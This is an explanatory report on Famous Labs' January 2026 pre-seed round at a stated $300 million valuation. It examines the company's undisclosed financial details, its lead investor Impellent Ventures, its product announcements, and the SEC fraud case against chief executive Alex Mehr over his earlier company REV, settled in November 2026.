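# Famous Labs' pre-seed round at a $300 million valuation

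## What Famous Labs announced in January 2026

Famous Labs is a Miami software company that sells services built on generative AI, including Famous.ai and SuperCool. In a press release on 21 January, Famous Labs (2026) announced that it had closed a pre-seed round at a $300 million valuation, led by the venture capital firm Impellent Ventures. The company also said its annual revenue run rate was $32 million. It first issued the release through EZ Newswire, a service that distributes company announcements, and published nearly the same text through a second service, Newsfile, the next morning.

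Famous.ai is an AI app builder that turns a written description into working web applications, iPhone and Android apps, and blockchain tools, according to the company's release *Famous.ai Announces Unified Platform for Building Web, Mobile, and Blockchain Applications* (2025). SuperCool, which launched on 27 October 2025, produces music, books, videos and reports from a description (Famous Labs, 2025). Whatever SuperCool contributes to the $32 million, it had been on the market for only twelve weeks when Famous Labs announced the financing.

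The company plans to spend the new money on product development, on winning more large business customers, and on infrastructure for "real-time creation at scale". It gave no amounts, and most software start-ups could list the same plans. In the release, Philip Beauregard, a partner at Impellent, praised the company's growth without giving a growth rate, and added that "the numbers validate that this shift is already underway". The two numbers in the release that could fit that description are the valuation and the run rate, and only the run rate measures the business.

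### The round and its price

A pre-seed round is, loosely, a start-up's first outside financing, usually raised before it has much revenue. The term has no legal definition. Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records for start-ups, uses it in its guide *Pre-seed funding* for any money raised before the seed round, typically to turn an idea into a first working product, but says there isn't much agreement beyond that. To chart the market, Walker (2026), in *Defining Pre-Seed With Real Quantitative Criteria*, used a working definition of $800,000 to $2 million in total, raised before any round that sets a share price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates sales of shares in the US, and its staff glossary of fundraising terms (SEC, 2024) has no entry for pre-seed but defines the seed round as typically a company's first.

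*State of Pre-Seed* (Shad, 2026) reports that some 3,000 US start-ups on Carta raised just over $2.3 billion in pre-seed money in the first quarter of 2026, an average of roughly $770,000 each.

The label "pre-seed" is an odd fit for Famous Labs. If the $32 million in yearly revenue it claims is accurate, the company is well past its first working product and is neither tiny nor new to selling. Such a company can still call its first outside round pre-seed, and that might be reasonable if it had funded itself until then.

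Impellent led the round. Fundable's database entry *Impellent Ventures* describes it as a generalist fund for pre-seed and seed rounds. The lead investor negotiates a round's terms, which the other investors then mostly accept, and often, though not always, puts in the most money. Impellent and Famous Labs therefore presumably agreed on the $300 million valuation.

A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors pay for part of it. Suppose a start-up sells $10 million of new shares at an agreed valuation of $40 million. If that is a pre-money valuation, it excludes the new cash, so the company is worth $50 million after the deal and the investor holds 10/50, or 20%. If it is a post-money valuation, it includes the cash, so the company was worth $30 million before the deal and the investor holds 10/40, or 25%.

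An investment *I* at a valuation *V* buys a share of *I*/(*V* + *I*) if *V* is pre-money and *I*/*V* if it is post-money. The difference shrinks as the investment gets smaller relative to the valuation, and for Famous Labs it is probably minor. Startup Intros (2026), a start-up database, lists $20 million raised but gives no source. At that amount, the new investors would hold about 6.3% if the $300 million valuation is pre-money and 6.7% if it is post-money.

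Not knowing the amount raised is a much bigger problem. A post-money valuation of $300 million could come from investors paying $60 million for a fifth of the company or $300,000 for a thousandth of it. The less investors pay, the less they risk if the price is wrong, so a valuation based on a $300,000 investment is much weaker evidence of what the company would fetch.

The round may also have set no price. Start-ups raise most pre-seed money through SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later round, if one happens. Shad's count covers only SAFEs and convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and notes made up 7% of the rounds. According to the SEC staff glossary, a SAFE generally defers the valuation to the later round. Many SAFEs do contain a valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which the money converts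 into shares.

Famous Labs did not name the instrument it used. If it used SAFEs, the $300 million is most likely a cap, which is the highest valuation at which an investor's money converts into shares. If the company later sells shares at a valuation of $150 million, an investor with a $300 million cap converts at $150 million. If the later valuation is $600 million, the investor converts at $300 million and gets about twice as many shares per dollar as the new investors. The cap protects the investor if the valuation rises, and it can be well above what either side thinks the company is worth today.

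### Run rate and ARR

An annual revenue run rate is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a year. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) says companies typically multiply the most recent month's revenue by 12, but can choose other methods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Willison quoted that formula two days later from Reuters Breakingviews, which attributed it to an unnamed source.

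Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a narrower measure that counts the yearly value of current subscriptions and excludes one-off sales. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, companies usually calculate it by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by twelve.

Take a company that opens for business in November, sells $1 million of its product that month and $2 million in December. Half of the December sales are monthly subscriptions and half are one-off purchases. At the end of the year, its owners could truthfully report any of these:

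| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate from the latest month | $2 million × 12 | $24 million |
| Run rate from both months | $3 million × 6 | $18 million |
| ARR | $1 million × 12 | $12 million |
| Revenue to date | $1 million + $2 million | $3 million |

Famous Labs called the $32 million an "annual revenue runrate" rather than annual recurring revenue (ARR), so it did not explicitly claim that the revenue recurs. If it multiplied the latest month's revenue by 12, revenue that month was about $2.7 million.

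The word "runrate" is only weak evidence of how the figure was calculated, because founders and investors no longer use it or "ARR" consistently. OnlyCFO's finance newsletter post *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World* complains that ARR now often stands for annual run-rate revenue, and points out that no formal accounting standard governs the figure. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle (2025), for the Fortune article *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’*, that founders were counting pilots, one-time deals and contracts that had not started yet as recurring revenue. In one case, a founder claimed $325,000 of ARR from a customer who had bought only a two-week pilot. None of this concerns Famous Labs specifically.

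### What the company did not disclose

Famous Labs did not state in the release:

- how much money it raised
- the instrument, that is, whether investors bought shares at a fixed price or signed SAFEs or convertible notes
- whether the $300 million is pre-money or post-money
- who invested besides Impellent (a round with a lead normally has other investors too)
- which period the run rate is based on, and whether one-off purchases and refunds count
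- how many paying customers it has
- whether it makes a profit or a loss

In its October 2025 release, Famous Labs also listed Deal.ai, which it described as a suite of AI apps. The January announcement names only Famous.ai and SuperCool as products, although its press contact has a Deal.ai address. It is unclear whether the $32 million includes sales of Deal.ai.

Knowing the number of customers would help a good deal in judging the revenue. The same $32 million a year could come from a hundred thousand people who each pay about $27 a month or from a hundred large companies that each pay $320,000 a year. Most of the individuals could cancel at short notice, while the large companies might have signed for a year or more, though Garfinkle also found start-ups counting contracts that the customer could leave after three months. Famous Labs named creators, founders, agencies and enterprises as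 its users but did not say how the revenue divides among them.

Profit or loss matters more here than for older kinds of software because an AI service costs its operator money each time a customer uses it. Garfinkle describes how the prices of a few big model suppliers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can skew a start-up's costs. A start-up with high sales can therefore still lose heavily. Without a cost figure, the $32 million doesn't show whether Famous Labs needed the new money to survive or just wanted to grow faster.

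Omissions like these are common, and US law generally allows private companies to make them. Public companies must file annual and quarterly reports. According to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company that has not registered a public offering must also file these reports if it lists its shares on a US exchange. The same applies if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors (people or firms that pass the SEC's tests, mostly of income and wealth). Few start-ups have that many shareholders after a first outside round. Companies generally begin filing when they decide to go public, according to the law firm site Cooley GO.

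Companies that sell shares privately also have to disclose little. According to the SEC's guidance for investors, a company using the common Regulation D exemptions has to file only a notice, Form D, and one relying directly on another exemption, Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, has to file nothing. Form D includes the size of the offering, the date of the first sale and the names of the executives. It could fill the first gap in the list above, but it can't replace a set of accounts.

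Readers therefore depend on what Famous Labs chooses to publish. Its investors have presumably seen more, though it is hard to know how much. Garfinkle reports that venture investors do not necessarily audit the companies they back, and that the checks before a deal often rest on trust. Impellent's decision to lead the round is some evidence that the revenue exists, because an investor with money at stake has a reason to look, but it is much weaker evidence than an independent accountant's audit. Federal law also prohibits misrepresentation in the sale of securities, which gave Famous Labs a reason to show its investors accurate figures but did not require it to show them to anyone else.

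For the largest AI companies this problem may be temporary. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* advised readers to treat that figure with caution until Anthropic published audited accounts, which a stock market listing would require. Famous Labs did not mention a listing in January.

In the meantime, readers can compare the release with other evidence. The company, its chief executive Alex Mehr and Impellent have made further statements that can be checked for consistency, although all three have an interest in a high figure. Form D notices, state company registers and court files are harder to shape for publicity, even where the company supplied the facts. The products are on sale, so anyone can check their prices and read customers' reports. Data on how long people keep paying for subscription apps can help show whether a $32 million run rate is likely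 to become $32 million of revenue over a full year. Data on other start-ups' financings can help show whether $300 million is a high price for the company.

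## What the company and its lead investor have said

Famous Labs put out at least ten announcements about itself and its products between October 2025 and November 2026. Only the January release on the financing includes a revenue figure, $32 million, and none gives the number of customers, users or employees. The company does not appear to have updated the revenue figure since January or said how much of it comes from each product.

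### The announcements in order

Famous Labs launched SuperCool on 27 October 2025. It said the product ran on the company's own "Synthetic General Intelligence" system, but did not say what the system consists of or whether it relies on models from suppliers such as OpenAI. On 13 November the company combined Famous.ai's previously separate tools for web, mobile and blockchain software in a single interface.

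Famous Labs added image, video and music generation to SuperCool on 19 December 2025. In *SuperCool Launches Integrated Image, Video, and Music Generation* (2025), the company wrote that SuperCool had first gained traction with written material such as reports, presentations and spreadsheets. But in October it had described a product that already made music and videos. On 16 May 2026 the company, which now spells the product's name "Supercool", launched Advanced Movie Maker, which makes video ads from a description (Supercool, 2026). It said the platform had previously focused on graphics, branded assets and marketing materials, although the features it listed in December had included promotional videos.

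Famous Labs presented video as a new ability three times in under seven months. The early videos may have been crude, and each release may have marked a real improvement, but it is hard to tell from these announcements what the product could do on a given day.

On 12 February, three weeks after announcing the round, the company moved into a different field by launching Heisenberg, a system that advises drug researchers on which molecules to make next (Famous Labs, 2026). Researchers can generate far more candidate molecules on a computer than they can afford to make and test. Heisenberg starts from a molecule they are already working on and recommends a few others, each with a hypothesis to test. The researchers make and test the molecules, enter the results (including the failures) and get revised recommendations. The company calls the system "quantum-informed" because it describes molecules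 by how their electrons are distributed as well as by the usual encodings of their structure.

Famous Labs did not name any customers for Heisenberg or drug programs that use it, and it published no comparison of the system's choices with those of human chemists or other software. Heisenberg probably contributed nothing to the $32 million, since it launched after the company published that figure. It also fits poorly with the January plans for the new money, which were mostly about creative software and larger business customers. When the company described its wider set of tools in May, it mentioned Famous.ai but not Heisenberg.

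Also in 2026, Famous Labs announced that Famous.ai could build a complete online store from a description, with its own payment system, FamousPay. The company wrote that it had "launched Famous.ai, an ecommerce platform", though it had been describing Famous.ai as an app builder since at least October 2025. FamousPay could make any future revenue figure harder to interpret. If a store built with Famous.ai sells a $100 jacket, Famous Labs might count only its fee on the payment or, much more aggressively, the whole $100.

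The three autumn releases were all about SuperCool, and none mentions Famous Labs. On 8 September Supercool (2026) announced a website builder. The October release introduced "Humanoid", software that logs in to a business's social media accounts to post, run ads and answer messages. The late November release promoted SuperCool as a way to test twenty versions of an ad before paying to show any of them.

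Most of the later announcements were aimed at small customers. In January the company said it wanted more large ones, but it pitched Advanced Movie Maker, the website builder and the ad testing to small businesses, and the store builder to people looking for passive income. This is some evidence, though not strong, that much of the revenue comes from customers who can cancel at short notice. A company can sell to large customers through a sales team without issuing a press release.

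Famous Labs has not updated its $32 million revenue figure, and the omission is also hard to interpret. A company whose revenue had doubled would have good reason to say so, especially if it wanted to raise more money. But Famous Labs gave no revenue figure in its three releases before January either, and such a figure is of little use to a shop owner deciding whether to buy a video tool.

### Deal.ai and the changing list of products

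By January 2026, SuperCool had replaced Deal.ai on Famous Labs' list of products, and the Deal.ai name remained only in the press contact's email address. In February, the company used a Famous Labs address in the Newsfile copy of the Heisenberg announcement but kept the Deal.ai address in the EZ Newswire copy of the same day (Famous Labs, 2026). So Deal.ai still seems to have had some part in running the company at the time of the round.

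Deal.ai sells tools for making marketing material, including AI-generated video ads and images, headlines, email campaigns and client proposals, according to *deal.ai*, a profile on the jobs site Built In Austin. Customers can also use Deal.ai to turn their own videos into an online course or to build an AI "coach" that answers questions in their field. The profile says Deal.ai started in 2022, has its headquarters in Austin and employs 20 people. Because the profile is undated and covers only Deal.ai, dividing the $32 million by 20 would not give a reliable per-employee figure for the group.

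Under the wording of the January release, the run rate could include Deal.ai's sales. Famous Labs said its portfolio "includes" Famous.ai and SuperCool and credited the revenue to "its AI-native platforms", a phrase that could easily cover Deal.ai.

This matters because Deal.ai had been around for roughly three years longer than SuperCool. If Deal.ai accounted for, say, $20 million of the $32 million, Famous.ai and SuperCool would have a combined run rate of $12 million, and the "rapid adoption" in the release would look much less impressive. But the older revenue might be more dependable, because customers who have already paid for two or three years are less likely to leave next month than people who signed up in the last few weeks.

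Famous Labs may also have moved Deal.ai's customers over to SuperCool. The products overlap heavily, since both make images and video ads for businesses. A transfer would help explain how Famous Labs could report this much revenue when its newest product had been on sale for twelve weeks, but the company has not said that it made one. By September SuperCool also overlapped with Famous.ai, since both built online stores and web apps. A breakdown of revenue by product would help, but one by customers' start dates would probably help more.

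### Impellent Ventures

David Brown founded Impellent Ventures in 2018. The firm is based in Rochester, New York, and he runs it with Philip Beauregard and Tariq Trotter, better known as Black Thought of the hip hop group The Roots. Beauregard joined in 2021 after selling two start-ups of his own, and Trotter followed in 2022, according to a profile of Beauregard in The New Bedford Light, a local Massachusetts news site.

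Impellent looks for founders outside the main technology centers. In Beta Boom's *David Brown Explains How a 'Ready Player One' Ethos is Shaped Impellent* (2025), another early-stage investor describes the fund as an attempt to give start-ups in other cities the access and opportunities they would have in Silicon Valley. A Miami company fits that strategy, but it is less clear how Famous Labs fits Impellent's usual stage. The venture data company Gilion describes the firm as aiming to be the "first call and first check" for entrepreneurs, and Beauregard told the New Bedford Light to think of "two founders in a garage". Famous Labs already had a $32 million run rate.

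Impellent's usual investment size fits even less well. The investor directory Angels Partners lists a range of $250,000 to $1.5 million, with $500,000 typical. Philip H. Beauregard's profile on the investor network NFX Signal gives a wider range of $100,000 to $5 million, with $1.5 million typical. The pre-seed rounds on that profile are also small, with totals of $1 million for Kidsy, $3 million for Evergrowth and $5 million for Patented.ai.

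Impellent can invest more than its funds would normally allow by collecting money for one deal at a time. AngelList's *Invest with Impellent Ventures Syndicate* describes one such arrangement, with 24 investors to date and a typical investment of $292,500. The firm has also set up separate vehicles. In a September Form D, ImpellentDeal (2025) reported raising $1.2 million from four investors. In a January Form D, ImpellentDeal2 (2026) reported raising $5,097,000 from 40 investors, with a first sale on 9 January, twelve days before Famous Labs announced its round.

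The timing of ImpellentDeal2 is suggestive, but Impellent did not name the company it was raising the money for, and it may have nothing to do with Famous Labs. If the $300 million is a post-money valuation at which the investors received or will receive shares, investments of these sizes would buy the following:

| Investment | Amount | Share of Famous Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the syndicate, per AngelList | $292,500 | 0.1% |
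| Typical for the firm, per Angels Partners | $500,000 | 0.17% |
| Typical for Beauregard, per NFX Signal | $1.5 million | 0.5% |
| Everything raised by ImpellentDeal2 | $5.1 million | 1.7% |

Impellent's own funds are too small to change this picture much, though sources disagree about their size. Free Startup Funding Database's *Impellent Ventures II, LP* lists the second fund at $75 million, with $57 million of "dry powder", meaning money not yet invested. Unicorn Nest, another investor database, lists a fund of the same date, November 2021, at $25 million. The first database probably took its numbers from a Form D, which records how much a fund hopes to raise and has raised so far, but not how much it has invested. If so, the $57 million was money Impellent still had to raise, and the fund had about $18 million at the time. A $5 million investment would have been more than a quarter of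 that.

Counts of Impellent's investments vary just as widely. Beauregard told the New Bedford Light that the firm had 46 portfolio companies, the largest of which was Pair Eyewear, a maker of glasses with interchangeable fronts. Fundable lists 12 investments, seven of them as lead investor, while Unicorn Nest lists 17 and only one as lead. Such databases are evidently unreliable for small private firms, so the cheque sizes above may also be wrong.

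### Why Impellent says it invested

According to the January release, Impellent led the round because of Famous Labs' "traction, revenue profile, and platform breadth". Traction normally means growth in customers or sales. The revenue profile is presumably how much revenue comes from subscriptions, from each product and from each type of customer. If so, Impellent has seen at least part of a breakdown that isn't public, and viewed it favourably. Platform breadth is the only reason outsiders can easily check. A wide range of products can bring in more customers, but it can also leave a small company with too much to maintain.

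Beauregard added that what stood out was "not just the growth" but "the inevitability". Nobody can check a claim of inevitability.

Impellent does not appear to have said anything further in public about the investment. In a long interview around June 2026, VentureFizz's *Episode 430*, Beauregard discussed several portfolio companies but never mentioned Famous Labs. When asked about the firm's investments, he brought up one company, which the transcript spells "Morrissey Market", and said it was probably growing faster than any of the others. The omission of Famous Labs may mean little, because VentureFizz covers the Boston technology scene and the host picked most of the companies they discussed.

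Beauregard said that Impellent bets on people and would rather learn how founders think than rely on a product strategy or a forecast. By his account, when Ben Jabbawy, a founder he had known for years, texted him about a possible new company, Beauregard immediately offered to invest and declined to hear the idea.

That can be a sensible way to back a proven founder who has no product yet, because there are no accounts to check, but it would be a poor way to verify a $32 million run rate. The interview doesn't show that Impellent skipped the accounts at Famous Labs, and the reference to a revenue profile suggests that it looked at some numbers. But the interview weakens the argument that the revenue must be real because a lead investor would have checked it. The small investments in the table weaken it further, since a firm with $500,000 at stake has less reason to pay for a thorough check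 than one with $50 million.

Impellent's interests also changed when the deal closed. An investor negotiating a price wants a low valuation, because its money then buys more of the company. After investing, it wants others to believe the company is worth at least the agreed valuation. Beauregard's praise came after the closing. Impellent was also trying to raise money of its own at the time. Private Equity International's *Impellent Ventures overview* lists a new fund that opened in August 2025. Leading a round at a $300 million valuation is a good selling point with potential investors in that fund.

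### How much weight a press release can bear

Companies pay newswires to distribute text that the companies supply. EZ Newswire marked the January release "Source: Famous Labs", and Newsfile gave the source as PRNews OU, apparently an agency. GetNews, which distributed the three autumn releases about SuperCool, says it does not guarantee their accuracy, and openPR, which published them, disclaims liability for their content.

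In the Newsfile copy of the Heisenberg release, the system produces "developability-aware" series of molecules, meaning that it considers whether a molecule could realistically become a drug. The EZ Newswire copy has the meaningless "ability-aware" instead, a small error which suggests that nobody read the release closely before publication.

A press release records the date and wording of a claim, so readers can compare it with later ones, as with the three introductions of video. The January release is also fairly good evidence that a round took place and that Impellent led it, because Impellent would probably have objected if Famous Labs had invented its role or Beauregard's remarks. For the $32 million, readers have only the company's word and the endorsement of an interested investor.

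Copies of the release on other sites are not independent confirmation. The website of the Mammoth Times, a local newspaper in California, carries the Famous Labs announcement with the byline "By: Newsfile". A local television station's site did the same with the May release on video ads. Someone who searches for the round will find the $300 million and $32 million figures on several sites that look like news outlets, and could easily mistake the copies for separate reports.

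No news organization appears to have reported the round independently, for example by interviewing other investors or seeing documents. The only figure about the round that did not come from the release is Startup Intros' unsourced $20 million, which may be a guess.

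## What public records show about the financing and the chief executive

Public records could fill some gaps in the January announcement. If Famous Labs filed a Form D with the SEC, it would show how much money the company had raised by the filing date. Court records show that the SEC sued the company's chief executive, Alex Mehr, four months before the announcement, alleging fraud at an earlier company. Mehr settled in November 2026 without admitting the allegations.

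### Form D and the amount raised

US companies must register securities with the SEC before selling them, unless an exemption applies. Most start-ups rely on Regulation D, which requires them to file a Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The first sale occurs when the first investor becomes irrevocably committed, which can be well before the round closes. Famous Labs' round had already closed when it was announced on 21 January, so any Form D was probably due before 5 February, 15 days after the announcement.

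On the form, a company gives its legal name, its executives and directors, the exemption it is using and the type of security. It also gives the total it hopes to raise, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It must disclose commissions for finding investors and any part of the proceeds that will go to its executives. The form has no line for valuation, so it couldn't confirm the $300 million.

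It might give a revenue range, although companies can decline to disclose one. The range covers the last completed financial year, so a fast-growing company could truthfully announce a $32 million run rate and still tick $5 million to $25 million instead of $25 million to $100 million.

The absence of a Form D would prove little. Famous Labs may have relied on Section 4(a)(2), which requires no notice. Some companies that should file do so late or never, partly because missing the deadline doesn't by itself lose them the exemption. Companies also file under their legal names, so a search for Famous Labs, Famous.ai, SuperCool and Deal.ai could miss a notice filed under a different name. When investors pool their money in a separate vehicle, the notice for that vehicle need not identify the company they are investing in, as with ImpellentDeal2.

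The StartupIntros database lists the round at $20 million, a figure that Famous Labs did not publish, and cites no source. The entry dates the announcement to 22 January, the day the second newswire copy came out, and names Philip Beauregard personally as the lead. It leaves the valuation blank, although the $300 million was in the headline of the release. The $20 million is far more than Impellent usually invests. If the figure is right, most of the money probably came from investors whom Famous Labs has not named.

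### Mehr's career before Famous Labs

Mehr came to the US from Iran for graduate school and received a doctorate in mechanical engineering from the University of Maryland in 2003, with a dissertation on the optimal design of complex engineering systems. He then worked on several space flights at NASA, according to *UMD Mechanical Engineering Alumnus Mehr Acquires Pier 1 Imports* (University of Maryland, 2020).

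In 2007 Alex Mehr co-founded the online dating service Zoosk with Shayan Zadeh, a friend from his student days. Zoosk had revenue of $178 million in 2013 and lost $2.6 million. Mehr and Zadeh stopped running it in December 2014, and the dating company Spark Networks acquired it in July 2019. A podcast biography in *Serial Entrepreneur, Tech Visionary & CEO/Founder of Famous.ai & Deal.ai Alex Mehr* (Dimino, 2025) credits Zoosk with more than $200 million in annual revenue "before a successful exit". Mehr had left the top job more than four years before the sale, though he may still have owned shares.

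His next large venture was with Tai Lopez, an internet personality who sold online courses and had become famous through YouTube ads. The two had worked together on other online businesses, including MentorBox. By March 2020, Mehr was co-owner and president of the women's clothing brand Dressbarn. In an interview for the University of Maryland's *Brand Savior* (2020), he said that building an internet brand from scratch was slower than buying a brand with a large following and moving its sales online.

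Mehr and Lopez applied this idea through Retail Ecommerce Ventures (REV), a holding company in the Miami area. REV bought the names and online businesses of failing retailers, without keeping their stores. It won Pier 1 Imports at a bankruptcy auction in July 2020 with a $31 million bid. In Middle Market Growth's *Discussing Today's Retail and E-commerce Deal Pipeline with Dr. Alex Mehr* (2021), Mehr, by then REV's chief executive, said the firm had bought nine brands in 2020. He said it used their customer numbers to predict how a similar brand would do online, then worked backward to a price, which it could now do "rather accurately."

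Secured creditors, who can seize a borrower's assets if it fails to pay, foreclosed on REV's assets in 2023, according to SGB Online's *SEC Says Modell's SG Brand Buyer Ran Ponzi Scheme*. Retail Dive, a trade news site, reported that REV stopped operating in 2024.

REV's co-founder and the chief executive of Famous Labs are almost certainly the same person, although the January release on the financing does not mention REV. Tubefilter (2025), a news site about online video, reported that REV's Mehr said he now ran businesses called Famous.ai and Deal.ai. A month later, Famous Labs described itself as the company behind those two products and named Alex Mehr as its CEO. Dimino's guest also has the same engineering doctorate, NASA job and role at Zoosk as the REV co-owner in the university's profile, though Dimino's short biography of him skips from Zoosk to Famous.ai.

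### The SEC's allegations about REV

The SEC sued Mehr, Lopez and REV's chief operating officer, Maya Burkenroad, in the federal court for the Southern District of Florida in September 2025. The SEC's notice about the suit, *Taino Adrian Lopez, Alexander Farhang Mehr, and Maya Rose Burkenroad* (2025), alleges that the three raised about $112 million from hundreds of investors between April 2020 and November 2022 through fraudulent offerings of securities in eight REV companies, including those behind Pier 1, Dress Barn and RadioShack.

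Some reports give a much higher total. Hilton (2026), in *SEC in 'active and detailed' settlement talks with accused scammer Tai Lopez*, wrote that the defendants allegedly raised more than $230 million from 660 investors. The SEC attributed $112 million of this total to the fraudulent offerings.

Investors could buy unsecured notes that promised up to 25% a year, or ownership units with a monthly dividend of up to 2.083%, which is also 25% a year. According to FX News Group's summary of the complaint, *SEC takes people behind RadioShack brand buyer to Court for securities fraud*, the SEC alleged that some of the brands had revenue but none made a profit. The defendants allegedly covered the payments to investors with loans, cash advances, money from new and existing investors, and transfers between brands.

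The SEC described at least $5.9 million of the payments to investors as "Ponzi-like," meaning the money came from other investors rather than from profits. It also said that at least $5.9 million was moved directly between the brands, although investors had been told their money would stay with the brand they chose. The two figures may well describe the same money. Separately, the SEC alleged that the defendants misappropriated about $16.1 million for the personal use of Lopez and Mehr. Its notice does not divide that sum between the two men.

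The allegations about REV's finances are the most relevant to Famous Labs. According to Retail Dive, the SEC cited an email in which Lopez told investors that Dress Barn and Stein Mart were "on fire" and that "cash flow is strong". Internal statements allegedly showed that Dress Barn lost nearly $13.7 million in 2020 and $10.7 million in 2021, and investors who asked for the statements did not get them. REV and its brands together allegedly lost between $3.8 million and $12 million a month in the year to October 2022. The SEC accused Mehr, as well as Lopez, of making material misstatements about the success and profitability of the business.

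Mehr does not appear to have answered the allegations publicly. He did not immediately respond to CBS News' request for comment for *Buyers of Radio Shack, Pier 1 Imports and other brands accused*, and SGB Online reported that neither he nor Lopez had responded to the media.

The SEC can bring only civil cases, so any criminal charges would have to come from prosecutors. TBPN Digest's *Tai Lopez charged in 122m fraud* (2026) reported in February that the FBI was conducting a parallel criminal investigation and that it had not led to charges. This report is weak evidence because its headline puts the fraud at $122 million, while the SEC's figure was $112 million, and its summary treats the whole $230 million as proceeds of the alleged scheme. The other reports on the case do not mention an FBI investigation, and it is unclear whether one existed or is still open.

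### The settlement and the timing of the round

The case never reached trial. By late February 2026, the court had administratively closed it, removing it from the active docket without a decision, while the two sides negotiated. Hilton reported that the defendants were giving documents to the SEC's staff, who wanted more time to analyze "detailed financial information". On 30 June, the SEC told the court that Mehr and Burkenroad had agreed "on all the core terms", but one issue with Lopez remained, according to Hilton (2026) in *SEC nears settlement with accused scammer Tai Lopez*.

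On 25 November, Judge Rodolfo Ruiz approved the settlements as consent judgments, which are court orders on terms the parties have agreed. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Would-Be RadioShack Revivers Settle SEC Fraud Suit Allegations* (2026), Mehr will pay $1.2 million, Lopez $5.2 million and Burkenroad $200,000. The payments by Mehr and Lopez combine a civil penalty, interest and disgorgement (giving up profits from the alleged conduct). The court also barred all three from serving as company officers or directors, though they may reapply after two years. None of them admitted the SEC's claims.

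Reports differ slightly on the total. Bloomberg put it at more than $6.8 million, but the three amounts it gave add up to $6.6 million, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. *Former RadioShack owners ordered to pay SEC over $6.6M* (James, 2026) gives the lower total. Mehr's payment is about $1.2 million in both accounts.

That payment is small compared with the $16.1 million that the SEC said he and Lopez had taken for themselves. Even together, the two men will pay only about 40% of that amount. The SEC may have doubted that it could prove or collect the full sum, or Mehr's share may have been much smaller than Lopez's. It is hard to tell which from the size of the settlement.

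Famous Labs announced its round in the middle of all this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | The SEC announces its suit |
| 27 October 2025 | Famous Labs launches SuperCool |
| 21 January 2026 | Famous Labs announces the round |
| 27 February 2026 | The parties report settlement talks to the court |
| 30 June 2026 | The SEC reports agreement with Mehr on the core terms |
| 25 November 2026 | The judge approves the settlements |

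Unless the investors settled the price before late September, they agreed to a $300 million valuation while the chief executive was a defendant in an unresolved fraud case. Impellent almost certainly knew about the suit by January, since national news outlets had covered it, but it mentioned only the company's strengths when it explained the investment. Famous Labs probably had to tell its investors about the suit, because the law prohibits misleading omissions in selling securities, and most investors would want to know that the SEC had accused the chief executive of fraud.

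An investor who knows about such a case might ask for a lower price, more proof or better protection. A common protection is a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to get their money back before the founders receive anything if someone buys the company. With enough protection, an investor can accept a high headline valuation at fairly low risk. Famous Labs has not published the terms, so the $300 million valuation doesn't show that investors dismissed the SEC's allegations.

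### Whether the judgment restricts Famous Labs

The officer-and-director bar probably does not prevent Mehr from running Famous Labs while it is private. Federal securities laws let a court bar a person from serving as an officer or director of companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) used this wording for a bar in another SEC case. If Mehr's judgment has the same wording, the bar will affect his role at Famous Labs only if the company lists its shares or gains enough shareholders that it must report like a public company.

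This still affects investors, who usually make their money when a start-up goes public or another company buys it. Famous Labs would need a different chief executive to go public before late November 2028, and even after that date Mehr would need permission to return to the job. A public company could buy Famous Labs and employ him, but not as an officer or director.

Another SEC rule could affect the company much sooner. Rule 506 is the exemption in Regulation D that start-ups use most, because it sets no limit on the amount they raise and spares them from registering the sale in each state. Under Rule 506(d), often called the "bad actor" rule, a company loses this exemption if certain people connected with it have a disqualifying event, including directors, executive officers and anyone who holds at least 20% of the voting shares. As chief executive, Mehr is covered regardless of his shareholding.

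The SEC's complaint did not prevent Famous Labs from using Rule 506 in January because a pending lawsuit is not a disqualifying event under the rule. An officer-and-director bar is not one either. A court injunction is disqualifying if it was issued in the previous five years and still forbids a person from certain conduct in buying or selling securities. The SEC asked for permanent injunctions against all three defendants, and consent judgments in its fraud cases usually include one. Claims Journal mentions the payments and the bars but no injunction.

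If Mehr's judgment contains an injunction of this kind, Famous Labs generally could not use Rule 506 until late November 2031, unless he gave up his posts and held less than 20% of the votes. The disqualification would not apply if the SEC waived it for good cause or the court advised in writing that it should not apply. Famous Labs could also sell shares directly under Section 4(a)(2), which has no bad actor rule, but it would then have to comply with the securities law of each state where it had investors. Later rounds would still be possible, though probably slower and more expensive.

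### What the case implies for the 2026 figures

The SEC notice is about REV and makes no allegation about Famous Labs. The alleged fraud ended in November 2022, more than three years before Famous Labs published its $32 million run rate. No court has ruled on whether the allegations were true, and the settlement doesn't show whether they were, because defendants settle both strong and weak cases. Nothing in the case is direct evidence that the 2026 figures are wrong.

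The SEC investigated Mehr's previous company and accused him of misleading its investors about its finances, which is a reason for more caution about figures that rest on Famous Labs' word. With most start-ups, it is reasonable to assume that a published revenue figure is at least roughly right, because a founder who invents one risks a fraud case. That assumption is weaker here, though how much weaker depends on the weight one gives to allegations that Mehr neither admitted nor had to answer at trial.

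The SEC claimed that REV had real revenue but heavy losses, and that its founders told investors the business was doing well. Even if every allegation is true, there is more reason to ask about Famous Labs' undisclosed costs than about whether its revenue exists.

REV had promised its investors regular payments of up to 25% a year, so it needed cash for them even when it was losing money. Famous Labs probably made no such promise. Start-ups that sell ordinary venture shares or SAFEs normally owe investors no regular payments, and if Famous Labs sold these, it would not need new investors' money to cover promised returns.

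Mehr also had good reason to be careful in January, when the SEC was asking a court to penalize him for misstating a company's finances. A false revenue figure in a press release could have made his position much worse. This supports the $32 million figure only slightly, because there is no sign that the SEC ever examined Famous Labs' revenue.

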